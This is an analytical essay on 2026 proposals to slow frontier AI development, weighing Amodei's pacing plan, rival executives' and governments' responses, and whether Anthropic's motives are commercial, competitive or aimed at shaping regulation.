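In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed on 12 September that the whole industry slow down. He wanted each developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

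Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Under Musk's version, the public would go without new products while the companies kept racing internally.

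Someone who thinks AI's benefits are too large to delay wouldn't want all developers to slow down at once, because that would delay the benefits most. Amodei still expects great medical benefits from AI, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But if he means his proposal for a joint slowdown, Anthropic avoids slowing down alone because of competition, as in the race models, rather than because of the benefits. That holds whether he fears losing money or fears that less careful companies will take the lead.

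The weak point in this inference is that a chief executive gives up nothing by offering to slow down on a condition that nobody expects to be met. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, while a Chinese state newspaper called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Companies also face antitrust law if they agree on a slower pace. Letting in evaluators is better evidence of sincerity. METR did enter Anthropic and publish its findings, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

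Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security. The benefits explanation predicts that a developer would be willing to delay its own model but not to join a collective slowdown. However, his answer fits a commercial motive just as well, because Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and a slowdown that kept every company in its place would have kept Meta behind.

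### Protecting a lead or heading off a law

A leading AI company might want everyone to slow down so that it can stay ahead. Whether the speed limit proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would preserve its lead depends on what triggers the limit. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Suppose one company is 90 days ahead of another and the wait is 90 days. If each company must wait when it reaches a given level of capability, the gap stays at 90 days. If only a model that sets a new record triggers the wait, the second company catches up.

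The proposal covers developers at or near the frontier, so it would probably preserve the order among the leaders while letting companies further behind catch up. It would therefore do little to keep out newcomers until they got close to the frontier, when they would find the evaluators, tests and waiting periods harder to afford than Anthropic would. The suspicion also depends on Anthropic having had a secure lead. By Mowshowitz's account, it was struggling against OpenAI in the third quarter, so it may have wanted time to catch up. But OpenAI, which had just released Astra, also agreed to the principle.

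Amodei's essays don't fit well with another possibility, that companies offer voluntary restraint to make a law seem unnecessary. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules. By November he wanted authorities to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases. He also wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to stay liable for carelessness even when they complied with the rules. These terms would expose Anthropic to costs that a voluntary pledge wouldn't.

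The draft bill that Anthropic was showing to congressional staff in October was much weaker. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the full text became public, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the part about state laws. The draft may have been a compromise that Anthropic thought could pass, but it's awkward that the company circulated the weaker version in private.

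Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has little choice. OpenAI went further in a statement on 30 November. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every other frontier developer to promise the same, but it gave no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

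In January Anthropic will have to decide whether its protections are good enough to begin pretraining. If it waits again while its rivals release new models, the delay will cost more, and the share sale will no longer plausibly explain it.
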